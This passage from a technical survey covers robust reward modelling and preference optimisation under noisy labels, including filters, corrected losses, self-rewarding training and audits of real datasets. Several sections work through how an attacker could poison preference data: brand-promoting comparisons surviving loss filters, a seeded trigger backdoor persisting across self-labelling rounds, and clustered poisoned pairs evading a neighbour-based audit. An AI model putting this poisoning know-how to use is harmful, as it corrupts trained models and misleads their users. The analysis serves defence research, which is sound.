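| Peer selection and ordering | 74.4 |

Ordering alone, with no labels deleted, produced 7 of the 10 points gained. The lead over ordinary training was slightly larger without added flips, at 11 points, so this lead is weak evidence of robustness to the flips. The ordinary model's scores without added flips are identical to its scores for UltraFeedback with 40% flips, so one set is probably a copying error. On held-out helpful–harmless pairs with 40% flips, CRM led by only 1.1 points.

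CRM was also modestly better at finding flipped labels. When 40% of labels were flipped, they made up 83% of the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss under CRM, and 78% under ordinary training. Deleting those comparisons would leave 11% of the remaining labels wrong with CRM and 15% with ordinary training.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models for robot control. In each batch, the first model picks the 60% of comparisons on which its loss is lowest, and the second trains on them. The second picks for the third in the same way, and the third for the first. On a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, this raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. Out of every 100 labels, the filter therefore keeps about 48 correct and 12 flipped ones, and removes about 12 correct and 28 flipped ones. Reward models that picked their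 own training data did worse than this three-model method but better than PEBBLE, which does not filter.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations to train the policy. On the button task with 40% of the preference labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely, peer selection reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. More than half of the final success rate therefore depended on the demonstration, which is clean data from outside the preference labels.

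### ROPO: a tolerant loss and a filter

Liang and colleagues start from a weighted loss in which each comparison has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to a fixed total. They prove that each of the best weights is either 0 or 1, so reweighting under this constraint amounts to deleting comparisons. Apart from the choice of loss, the problem is the same as trimmed maximum likelihood.

Their loss combines the DPO loss $\ell(z)$ with the symmetric sigmoid loss $\sigma(-z)$:

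$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big(\ell(z)+\alpha\,\sigma(-z)\big).$$

At their setting of $\alpha=14$, a label on an undecided pair has a gradient weight of 1.00, and a label that contradicts the policy by 3 has a weight of 0.39. Under DPO these weights are 0.50 and 0.95. The ROPO weight never falls below about 0.25 for contradicting labels, so even extreme ones keep some influence. Training alternates between the following steps:

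1. Train the policy on the current comparisons with this loss.
2. Delete the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss.
3. For each deleted comparison, sample new responses from the policy and pair each one with both original responses, always labelling the original as better. Add the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss separates flipped labels from correct ones better than the DPO loss. When 30% of labels are flipped and the better response in each of two pairs wins 60% of the time, their theorem requires DPO's predicted probabilities to be within 4 percentage points of their optimum. The sigmoid loss allows an error of up to 50 points. But flips move DPO's optimum to 54%, while the sigmoid loss's optimum is 100%, so both conditions only require the model to give the better response a probability above 50%. The measured shares of 60% and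 34% are better evidence for the sigmoid loss than the theorem is.

An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback shows the contribution of each part. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Training | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filter and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

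The paper calls the filter the most effective part, but the loss contributed more than twice as much as the filter at both flip rates. The new responses helped most without added flips. They also add training data that DPO did not have. Their labels become less reliable as the policy improves, because its responses may then be better than the originals.

### SelectiveRM: matching labels to similar responses

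A comparison can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because the model has not yet learned that kind of case. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, try to distinguish these cases by looking at similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, learns from ratings of single responses rather than from pairs, and they reduce each rating to good or bad.

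Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one collection of items with another. SelectiveRM matches recorded ratings with predicted ones and may leave some unmatched:

1. Convert each prompt and response into a vector $e_i$ with a frozen language model.
2. Predict a rating $\hat r_j$ for every response.
3. Set the cost of matching recorded rating $r_i$ with prediction $\hat r_j$ to $\|e_i-e_j\|^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$, where $\ell$ is now the loss between a rating and a prediction.
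4. Find the cheapest matching that covers only a share $\kappa$ of the data.
5. Update the reward model on the matched ratings, weighted by how much of each the plan matches.

Suppose a response is rated "bad" but the model predicts a 90% chance that it is good. The cross-entropy loss is 2.30, so an ordinary filter might delete the rating. Now suppose a neighbour at a squared distance of 0.2 has a predicted 20% chance of being good. If the rating is matched with that neighbour, the squared distance plus the neighbour's loss is $0.2+0.22=0.42$, and a filter that uses this sum may keep the rating.

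The theorem behind the method bounds the true loss only on the selected responses, so the bound does not cover the deleted ones. The theorem also requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, which squared error and cross-entropy do not.

Pan and colleagues flipped some of the training ratings, then trained a small network on frozen features from an existing reward model. SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though its lead over the best of 15 other denoising methods was small. Using it as the reward for reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.727 to 0.745.

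An ablation raises doubts about why the method works. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings, the full method had an error of 0.057, a version without the distance between responses had 0.062, and ordinary training had 0.089. It is unclear why the version without the distance did so well, because its matching cost, as described, does not depend on which response received a rating. Shuffling the ratings within a batch would therefore leave its loss unchanged.

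### Results by measure

Each row below uses a different measure, so figures can only be compared within a row. Higher is better except for squared error. "Best alternative" is the strongest other method for which the study gives a figure.

| Method | Task or data | Label errors | Measure | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | Walking robot | 30% random flips | Return | 431 | 572 | 741 |
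| RIME | Button pressing | 30% random flips | Success, % | 22 | 74 | 80 |
| TREND | Drawer opening | 36% errors by a vision-language model | Success, % | about 20 | about 40 | about 90 |
| CRM | Helpful–harmless | 40% random flips | RewardBench accuracy, % | 64.4 | 62.8 | 74.4 |
| CRM | Helpful–harmless | 40% random flips | Held-out accuracy, % | 60.0 | 59.5 | 61.1 |
| ROPO | Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B | 40% random flips | Win rate, % | 49.6 | 52.6 | 75.8 |
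| ROPO | UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 40% random flips | Win rate, % | 82.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| SelectiveRM | PKU-SafeRLHF | Flipped ratings | Squared error | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

In every row, the strongest competitor to CRM and ROPO was rDPO or conservative DPO, and neither did much better than ordinary training. ROPO's lead over DPO on summaries grew from 16 points with no added flips to 26 points with 40% added flips, which is clearer evidence of robustness than CRM's steady lead.

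### When filtering deletes the wrong labels

Like trimmed maximum likelihood, a small-loss filter can delete honest labels and keep an attacker's. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 comparisons in which the longer answer is usually better. In 50 of them, the longer answer contains a subtle mistake and the annotator correctly chooses the shorter one. An attacker then adds 100 comparisons between equally long answers and always labels the one that recommends a certain brand as better.

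Suppose the model has learned weights for length and the brand but cannot yet detect subtle mistakes. The longer answer wins 750 of the 900 honest comparisons, so the fitted weight on length is $\log 5\approx 1.61$. The attacker's labels all favor the brand, so its weight rises to a cap of 3.

| Comparisons | Number | Probability of the label | Loss | After deleting 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better, correct label | 750 | 0.83 | 0.18 | kept |
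| Longer answer better, flipped label | 100 | 0.17 | 1.79 | deleted |
| Shorter answer better, correct label | 50 | 0.17 | 1.79 | deleted |
| Attacker's comparisons | 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | kept |

The filter removes every random flip, so it would score very well in an experiment that counted only those flips. It also removes all the evidence that a longer answer can be worse. After refitting, the weight on length rises to the cap, and the probability the model gives a correct, shorter answer falls from 17% to 5%. The attacker's share of the data grows from 10% to about 12%. A second reward model with the same preference for length would delete the same comparisons, so peer selection would not help. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for SelectiveRM, whose premise may fail when adversarial errors imitate the patterns of clean data.

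CRM may reduce accuracy on hard cases. On Chat Hard, RewardBench's set of difficult conversational comparisons, training on helpful–harmless data with 40% flips gave 34.9% accuracy with CRM and 44.1% without it. On Skywork data the figures were 54.2% and 59.0%. At lower flip rates, CRM was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The filtering baseline in the R3M experiments also had mixed results.

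### The limits of injected flips

Nearly all these experiments add random flips to data that already contain unknown errors. If a share $\eta_0$ of the labels is already wrong and a share $\eta$ is then flipped independently, the total error rate is $\eta_0+\eta-2\eta_0\eta$. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–30% of the labels in the helpful–harmless data are wrong. If the rate is 25%, flipping 20% or 40% of the labels gives a total error rate of 35% or 45%, so the labels used for the column marked 40% are close to random.

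Errors in the test labels also shrink the measured differences between methods. If 25% of held-out labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 75%, and a true improvement of 10 points in ranking accuracy appears as 5 points.

Several methods also benefit from information about the flips that a developer would not have. CRM deletes a larger share of comparisons when the experimenters have added more flips. On the helpful–harmless data, the shares it deletes at 0% and 40% flips are the best on RewardBench of the four that Zhang and colleagues tried. With 40% flips, deleting 40% instead of 30% lowers accuracy from 74.4% to 69.8%. SelectiveRM works best when $\kappa$ is close to the true share of correct labels, and TREND's choice of 60% equals that share at its highest flip rate. ROPO avoids this problem by using a fixed 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by having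 experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data, which would be about 8,000 comparisons for the helpful–harmless dataset.

Two of the robotics studies include labeling errors that the researchers did not inject. Cheng and colleagues asked five students without robotics training to judge clips of a simulated robot learning backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Huang and colleagues used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model. TREND did well on drawer opening, where 36% of the labels were wrong, but it struggled on two other tasks where the error rate was as high as 50%.

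## Repeated training on self-labelled preferences

Filters and corrected losses usually work on a fixed dataset. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new responses in every round, a judge labels them, and DPO trains the next model on those labels. In self-rewarding training, the judge is the model itself, so a mistake in one round can affect both the responses and the labels of the next.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers for three rounds. The resulting model outperformed Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. They report that the model also became a better judge. The grading prompt, reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), awards up to five points, the first for relevance and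 the second for addressing a substantial part of the question. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics.

Models with about 7 billion parameters are poor at grading responses when prompted to do so. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore labels pairs by implicit reward, preferring the response with the higher $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the initial one. If training uses the same reference $\pi_0$, every label starts with a positive margin, because the preferred response is the one with the higher implicit reward. Losses and filters that detect errors by checking whether labels contradict the model then detect none, however many labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, but the theorem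 does not require the labels to be correct.

### A recursion for label errors

A simple recursion illustrates how errors can compound. Let $\eta_t$ be the share of wrong labels in round $t$, and suppose that

$$\eta_{t+1}=a+b\,\eta_t.$$

Here $a$ is the rate of new mistakes, and $b$ is the number of wrong labels that each current wrong label causes in the next round. With $a=0.05$ and $b=0.5$, the error rate settles at 0.10. Starting from 0.30, it falls to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125 over the first three rounds. With $b=1.2$ and the same $a$, it rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.25 and 0.35.

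Errors can also be severe when $b$ is below 1. At $b=0.9$, the error rate settles at $0.05/(1-0.9)=0.5$, which makes the labels no better than coin tosses. These values are illustrative, and a real training loop may not be linear. Self-labelling errors depend on content, so the corrections for random flips do not apply to them.

Fresh human labels reduce $b$ because their errors do not come from the model. If half the labels in each round come from people who are wrong 10% of the time, the recursion with $b=1.2$ becomes $\eta_{t+1}=0.075+0.6\,\eta_t$, which settles at about 0.19. Discarding pairs the judge labels with low confidence also helps, provided its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

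### Shared preferences and moving references

A judge and a policy that share a preference can reinforce each other. If a model overrates long answers, it writes more of them and then labels them as winners. An external judge can have the same effect if the policy learns its preferences. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model called PairRM to rank responses for DPO. Answers averaged 1,623 characters after training on other models' responses and 2,198 after training on the model's own, and repeated rounds made the length problem worse. A model's own responses also resemble each other more (mean similarity 0.86 against 0.64), which makes ranking mistakes more likely.

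Updating the reference policy compounds errors even if the label error rate stays constant. Suppose annotators do not care about length, but an attacker has created a false reward gap of 0.85 in favour of longer responses. DPO moves the policy's log-odds by $0.85/\beta$ relative to the reference. If the developer makes the new policy the reference and trains on fresh labels with the same bias, the policy moves by another $0.85/\beta$. After three rounds the total shift is $2.55/\beta$, compared with $0.85/\beta$ if the reference had stayed fixed. Shifts caused by true preferences grow in the same way, so updating the reference each round in effect divides the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ by the number of rounds.

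Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, compared reference models for judging responses, while still updating the reference model used for training. Their method, SPA, starts with 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by GPT-4, then has the model label its own responses. After one round, the model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 11.9%. The next round raised it to 19.6% when the model judged responses relative to the initial model, and to 17.7% when it judged them relative to the previous one. PairRM's labels gave 13.7%. These results support keeping the reference for judging fixed, but the test did not measure how many labels were wrong.

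### Best-of-N selection

Many methods generate $N$ responses and pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. This can reduce label errors when a judge's mistakes are random. If true quality and the judge's error are independent normal variables with equal variance, the judge ranks two random responses correctly 75% of the time. It ranks its highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of five correctly about 92% of the time.

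Selection is more dangerous when some bad responses reliably fool the judge. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, analyse this problem for mathematics, where a verifier may accept a solution whose reasoning is wrong. Let $f$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect solution, and let $\alpha$ be the share of solutions that are correct. Among accepted solutions, the share of false positives is

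$$\frac{(1-\alpha)f}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)f}.$$

A larger $N$ adds prompts on which the verifier accepts a solution only after many attempts. For prompts with an acceptance rate of $1/N$, the formula gives the share of false positives among accepted solutions as $f(N-1)/(1-f)$, as long as $N$ is at most $1/f$. With $f=0.05$, this share is 5% at $N=2$, 37% at $N=8$ and 79% at $N=16$. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share increases with $N$ for these prompts. The share across the whole dataset may be lower.

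They then had people and language models check accepted solutions. The table groups prompts by the number of attempts needed to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution, and gives the percentage of accepted solutions judged incorrect.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
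| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The increase is in the predicted direction but slower than the formula gives for a single value of $f$. Both models found far fewer errors than the human experts, so a developer who relied on a language model to check the labels would underestimate how many are wrong.

Larger $N$ did not always harm training. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy after four rounds was lower at $N=16$ (20.7%) than at $N=2$ (21.7%), but with Qwen3-4B it was higher (57.8% versus 56.7%).

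### The theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for a simplified version of the loop in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Each round uses the current model as the reference and fits the differences in this reward by squared error. If the fit is exact, the new policy is

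$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Training therefore makes likely responses even more likely, whether or not they are better. The theorem requires $\beta$ to be at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs per round. With 10,000 pairs and $\beta=0.01$, if a prompt has two possible responses with probabilities of 51% and 49%, one round raises the first to about 98%.

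The theorem assumes that the model class contains the optimal policy for the regularized objective. It also assumes that the model always gives its most likely response a probability of at least $c>0$, and that this response leads the next most likely one by at least $m>0$ in log-probability. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

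$$\frac{1}{m\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

$\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)$, where $y_0^*$ is the initial model's top response, so it is large when that response tends to have low probability. The error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and the term that depends on the initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail at a rate of at least order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, ignoring the size of the model class, and conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor initial model.

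The definitions weaken that conclusion because $c$ is the minimum confidence over all rounds, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$, $m=1$, $\delta=0.5$ and $\kappa_0=100$, the bound is 0.40 after one round, 0.26 after two and 0.22 after three, and it levels off at 0.20. The bound is much looser for long responses. If each of 100 tokens in the top response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and the bound exceeds 1.

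For log-linear policies with $d$ features, the bound has an extra factor of order $d^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 384 features, $d^{3/2}$ is about 7,500. A refined version of the bound removes this dependence on $d$ if the variance of the features is concentrated in a few directions.

The theorem includes no corrupted labels, because the model computes the reward differences exactly. It also does not compare the model's top response with a true preference, so a model that is confidently wrong on every prompt counts as a success. The theorem shows only that the model becomes confident, although Fu and colleagues call the result a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases. Raw log-probability was also the weakest of the four judging methods that Kim and colleagues compared, with a win rate of 12.4%.

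### Smoothing uncertain labels

SPA treats low confidence as a sign of label error. In each batch, it applies label smoothing to the 10% of pairs on which the model is least confident, giving the reversed label a weight of 0.1. A second step uses an extrapolated model to identify these pairs. This model moves the current model's outputs further from the reference model's, and is meant to imitate a better-trained model and depend less on the one that made the labels.

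After three rounds, self-labelling without these steps had a win rate of 19.91%. Smoothing raised it to 19.94%, and adding the extrapolation raised it to 21.13%. Training on the initial UltraFeedback labels alone gave 7.68%, so nearly all the improvement came from the extra data. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 20% is about 1.4 points. The small effect of smoothing is unsurprising, since smoothing a tenth of the labels by 0.1 moves only 1% of the total label weight.

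CREAM instead estimates the flip rate from disagreement between successive models. The current and previous models each rank five responses to every prompt, and $C$ is the average share of response pairs that they rank in the same order. Training pairs the best response with the worst, with weight $C$ on the label and $1-C$ on the reversed label. This is conservative DPO with a flip rate of $1-C$.

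Wang and colleagues trained two models for two rounds. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on five question-answering and mathematics tests. The external judge also used the correct answers to the training questions.

| Training | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labels, ordinary DPO | 81.0 | 80.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Self-labels, hand-tuned smoothing | 80.9 | 81.3 | 48.2 | 50.0 |
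| CREAM | 81.7 | 83.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| External judge | 83.1 | 82.1 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

Before these rounds, the accuracies were 80.2% and 49.4%. Ordinary self-labelling greatly reduced Llama-2's accuracy, and a hand-tuned smoothing rate prevented almost all of that loss. CREAM's estimated rate added more for Llama-3.

Agreement between models is a poor estimate of label accuracy when the models make the same mistakes. In the second round, successive CREAM models agreed on 92% of pairs, but none of the methods ranked more than 70% of test pairs correctly. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the two models would make the same mistake on at least 26% of them. CREAM's estimated flip rate would be 8%, while the true error rate would be at least 30%. Replacing the previous model with an external reward model in the consistency check raised Llama-2's first-round accuracy from 48.8% to 50.2%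 but made little difference for Llama-3.

### Changing the margin or the reference

Agreement-aware Iterative Preference Optimization (AIPO), the method of Shen and colleagues, adjusts the margin that DPO demands. Let $s_\theta$ and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the log-odds of the labelled winner over the loser under the policy and the reference. The main part of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

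A second part directly raises the probability of the winner. The policy must favour the winner by a larger margin if the reference agrees with the label, and by a smaller one if it disagrees. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the initial gradient weight is 0.62 for a label that the reference favours by 10 and 0.38 for one that it disfavours by 10.

This check is reasonable when a separate reward model supplies the labels, as in Shen and colleagues' main experiments. But with the self-reward in Fu and colleagues' theory, the reference always agrees with the label, so AIPO would strengthen both right and wrong labels.

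On Llama-3-8B, AIPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, another iterative method. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, the two were almost equal, with AIPO at 33.8% and SPPO at 34.0%. Shen and colleagues chose the round with the best Arena-Hard score, so these figures do not show whether later rounds got worse.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) averages the weights of the models from all earlier rounds and uses the merged model as the next reference model. It learns each model's share of the average from preference data, with a penalty that keeps any one share from growing too large. In each round of the experiments, a reward model labelled new responses from Llama-3.2-3B, and Fu and Xue then flipped some of the labels at random. The table gives win rates in percent against the supervised starting model.

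| Labels flipped | Ordinary, round 1 | Ordinary, round 2 | Ordinary, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With 10% flips, ordinary iterative DPO got worse in the third round even though the rate of added flips stayed the same, so a falling score is not evidence that labels are getting worse. Merging's third-round advantage was 6.9 points without added flips and 8.7 points with 10%, so most of it does not depend on the added flips. At the 10% flip rate, rDPO reached 65.9%, above every round of ordinary iterative DPO.

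Among these four methods, only CREAM's experiments compare rankings with true labels in each round. CREAM ranked pairs more accurately than ordinary self-rewarding, but still misranked at least 30% of them. The main results for SPA and AIPO are benchmark scores. Fu and Xue set the rate of added flips themselves, so their win rates do not show whether a self-labelling model makes more mistakes over time.

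### Does an adversarial seed grow or fade?

An attacker might corrupt only the small dataset used before self-labelling begins. In the recursion, the resulting extra errors shrink each round if $b$ is below 1 and grow if $b$ is above 1. A simple example suggests that the outcome also depends on how the model scores its responses.

Suppose a model recommends the attacker's brand in 1% of its answers to a product question, and training on the corrupted seed raises this to 10%. If the self-reward is raw log-probability, the answer without the brand gets the higher reward, and one exact update at $\beta=0.1$ almost eliminates the brand answer. If the reward is instead measured relative to the initial model, the brand answer scores $\log(0.10/0.01)\approx2.3$ and the other scores $\log(0.90/0.99)\approx-0.1$. The model then labels the brand answer as the winner whenever a pair contains one of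 each, which happens in 18% of random pairs, and the next round of training increases the brand's share. SPA spreads honest preferences from a small seed in the same way.

A seeded trigger backdoor could simply persist, because later rounds provide no direct evidence against it unless their prompts contain the trigger.

SPA's experiments with seeds of different sizes suggest that initial differences do not fade quickly. DPO on the seed alone had a win rate of 5.5% with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels and 9.3% with 10%. After two rounds of self-labelling, the win rates were 11.3% and 23.8%, so the difference had grown from 3.8 to 12.5 percentage points. But these experiments varied the size of the seed and did not deliberately corrupt its labels.

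In a closer test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct answers to mathematics problems with "0" and compared best-of-N selection with PACE, their method for correcting failed solutions. PACE shows the model its error and the recorded answer, and keeps the corrected reasoning only if the model can reach that answer from it again. The table gives accuracy in percent over four rounds. The last column gives the share of samples in which the model produced a solution matching a corrupted answer.

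| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Matched a corrupted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Best of 16 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| PACE | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 4.9 |

Best of 2 matched the fewest corrupted answers but lost the most accuracy. Rao and colleagues attribute this to too little useful training data, but best of 2 still had 3,722 pairs, compared with 4,221 from clean answers. The share of matches was measured at only one point, so it does not show whether wrong labels became more common over the rounds. The verifier checked answers against a corrupted key, whereas a self-rewarding model would use its own judgement.

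A direct test would corrupt only the initial labels, let the model label later rounds itself, and count how often it favours the attacker's choice in each round. The main experiments on SPA, CREAM, AIPO and TPMM-DPO do not include this test.

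## What audits of real preference data show, and telling error from attack

Several audits have tried to measure how many labels in real preference datasets are wrong before researchers add any flips. For Anthropic's helpful–harmless dataset alone, the results range from about 15% to 39%, largely because the audits count different things. None separates honest mistakes from deliberate mislabeling.

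### Labels that a classifier contradicts

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier that was not trained on it predicts a different label with high confidence.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels examined | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
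| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Helpful–harmless | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two datasets with by far the highest shares consist of comparisons, while the other three include ratings of single responses. The 321,600 helpful–harmless labels are exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that each preferred response counted as good and each rejected one as bad.

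Such a conversion makes sound judgements look like errors, because a fairly good response loses when its rival is excellent. Suppose the two responses in a pair are independent draws and the better one always wins. A response that is better than a share $u$ of all responses then wins with probability $u$. A classifier that sees one response at a time does best by predicting a win whenever $u$ is above one half. It still disagrees with $\int_0^1\min(u,1-u)\,du=\frac14$ of the labels, even though every comparison is correct. Cleanlab's rule is not identical to this classifier, so the estimate is rough, but much of the 39% may come from the conversion.

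A low share doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so a classifier trained on those ratings would learn GPT-4's systematic mistakes and agree with them.

### Labels that a language model faults

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, check whether each helpful–harmless label fits the labels of similar comparisons:

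1. Find the 15 comparisons with the most similar prompts.
2. Show a language model both responses and record the log-probability it gives to the human's choice.
3. Repeat this with one neighbour and its label in the prompt as an example, and average the change over the 15 neighbours.
4. Standardize the average against the neighbours' own averages, and flag comparisons with unusually low or high scores.

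A low score means the neighbours' labels make the human's choice look less likely. A high score usually means the model found the choice very unlikely without examples.

The procedure flagged 8,500 training pairs, or 5.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair alongside the neighbour that contradicted it most. It faulted 32.4% of the flagged labels, compared with 14.9% of a random sample.

The 14.9% is closer to an error rate for the dataset than the 32.4%, which describes a small group chosen for looking suspicious. If 14.9% held throughout, Gemini would mark about 24,000 training labels as wrong, and 2,750 of those were in the flagged group. But the random baseline varied, reaching 19.7% in another sample of the training data and 18.4% on the test data.

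The result also depends on the judge. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same test pairs as Gemini, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Gemini found 191 errors among the flagged test pairs, but all three models agreed on only 38 of those errors.

By the end of DPO training, the model ranked 41% of the faulted training pairs as labelled, compared with 71% of the clean ones. The faulted labels therefore conflict with the rest of the data, although a consistent minority taste would produce the same pattern. Flipping or deleting them raised test accuracy from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one training run per version. Deleting nearly all the flagged pairs without consulting a judge gave 68.79%, even though Gemini had cleared more than half of those pairs.

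An attacker who supplies a cluster of similar comparisons could probably evade this audit. If 100 poisoned comparisons share a trigger phrase, each one's nearest neighbours would also be poisoned and support its label. The standardization would remove any unusual score they had in common.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies ratings instead of comparisons. In PluriHarms, one of its two datasets, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the annotators who were least consistent across similar prompts changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

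Inconsistent annotators shifted the average rating as well as adding noise. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher, so including everyone made the verdicts more permissive. Some individual contradictions were extreme. One annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same request to defeat a reactor's safety systems. In PRISM, the other dataset, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

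Still, removing the same number of annotators at random would also overturn some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. The rating scale may also account for part of the 13-point difference. Annotators who rate nearly everything between 90 and 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so they can look consistent for that reason alone. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether filtering annotators by consistency improves a reward model.

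Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an earlier analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Errors that all the annotators share don't show up in disagreement rates.

### Shifts in the rater's state

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress during annotation changes which responses people prefer. They propose an audit protocol but do not measure how often this happens.

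In their model, a share $f$ of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, which changes their preference probability by $\delta$. This moves the recorded preference rate by $f\delta$, and collecting more labels does not reduce the shift. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, a 50% preference is recorded as 53%, which creates a false reward gap of 0.12 between the two responses. At $\beta=0.1$, this gap multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing the favored response over the other by about 3.3.

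An auditor would look for preferences that drift during a work session, change after a run of distressing prompts, or shift among many raters at once. This check requires timestamps and preferably rater identities. If preferences stayed stable after the auditor accounted for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

### Why none of these figures is a flip rate

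| Quantity | Figure | What can raise it besides wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful–harmless labels that a classifier contradicts | 39% | Judging a response without its rival |
| Random helpful–harmless labels that Gemini faults | 14.9% | Differences between Gemini's taste and the annotators' |
| Prompts whose harm verdict changes without the inconsistent annotators | 18.6% | Close majorities and the ends of the scale |
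| Examples on which annotators disagree | Over 30% | Different values or close pairs |

The theorems' $\eta$ covers only reversals made after the annotator has chosen, so estimating it from an audit requires knowing the original choices.

Using an audit's error rate as $\eta$ can badly distort the fitted rewards. If every pair has a reward gap of 1 and nobody has flipped any labels, an auditor who knows the true rewards would count as wrong the 27% of labels in which annotators honestly preferred the lower-reward response. A developer who then set $\eta=0.27$ in rDPO would correct for flips that never happened, and the fitted gap would become infinite.

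### Signatures of honest and malicious labels

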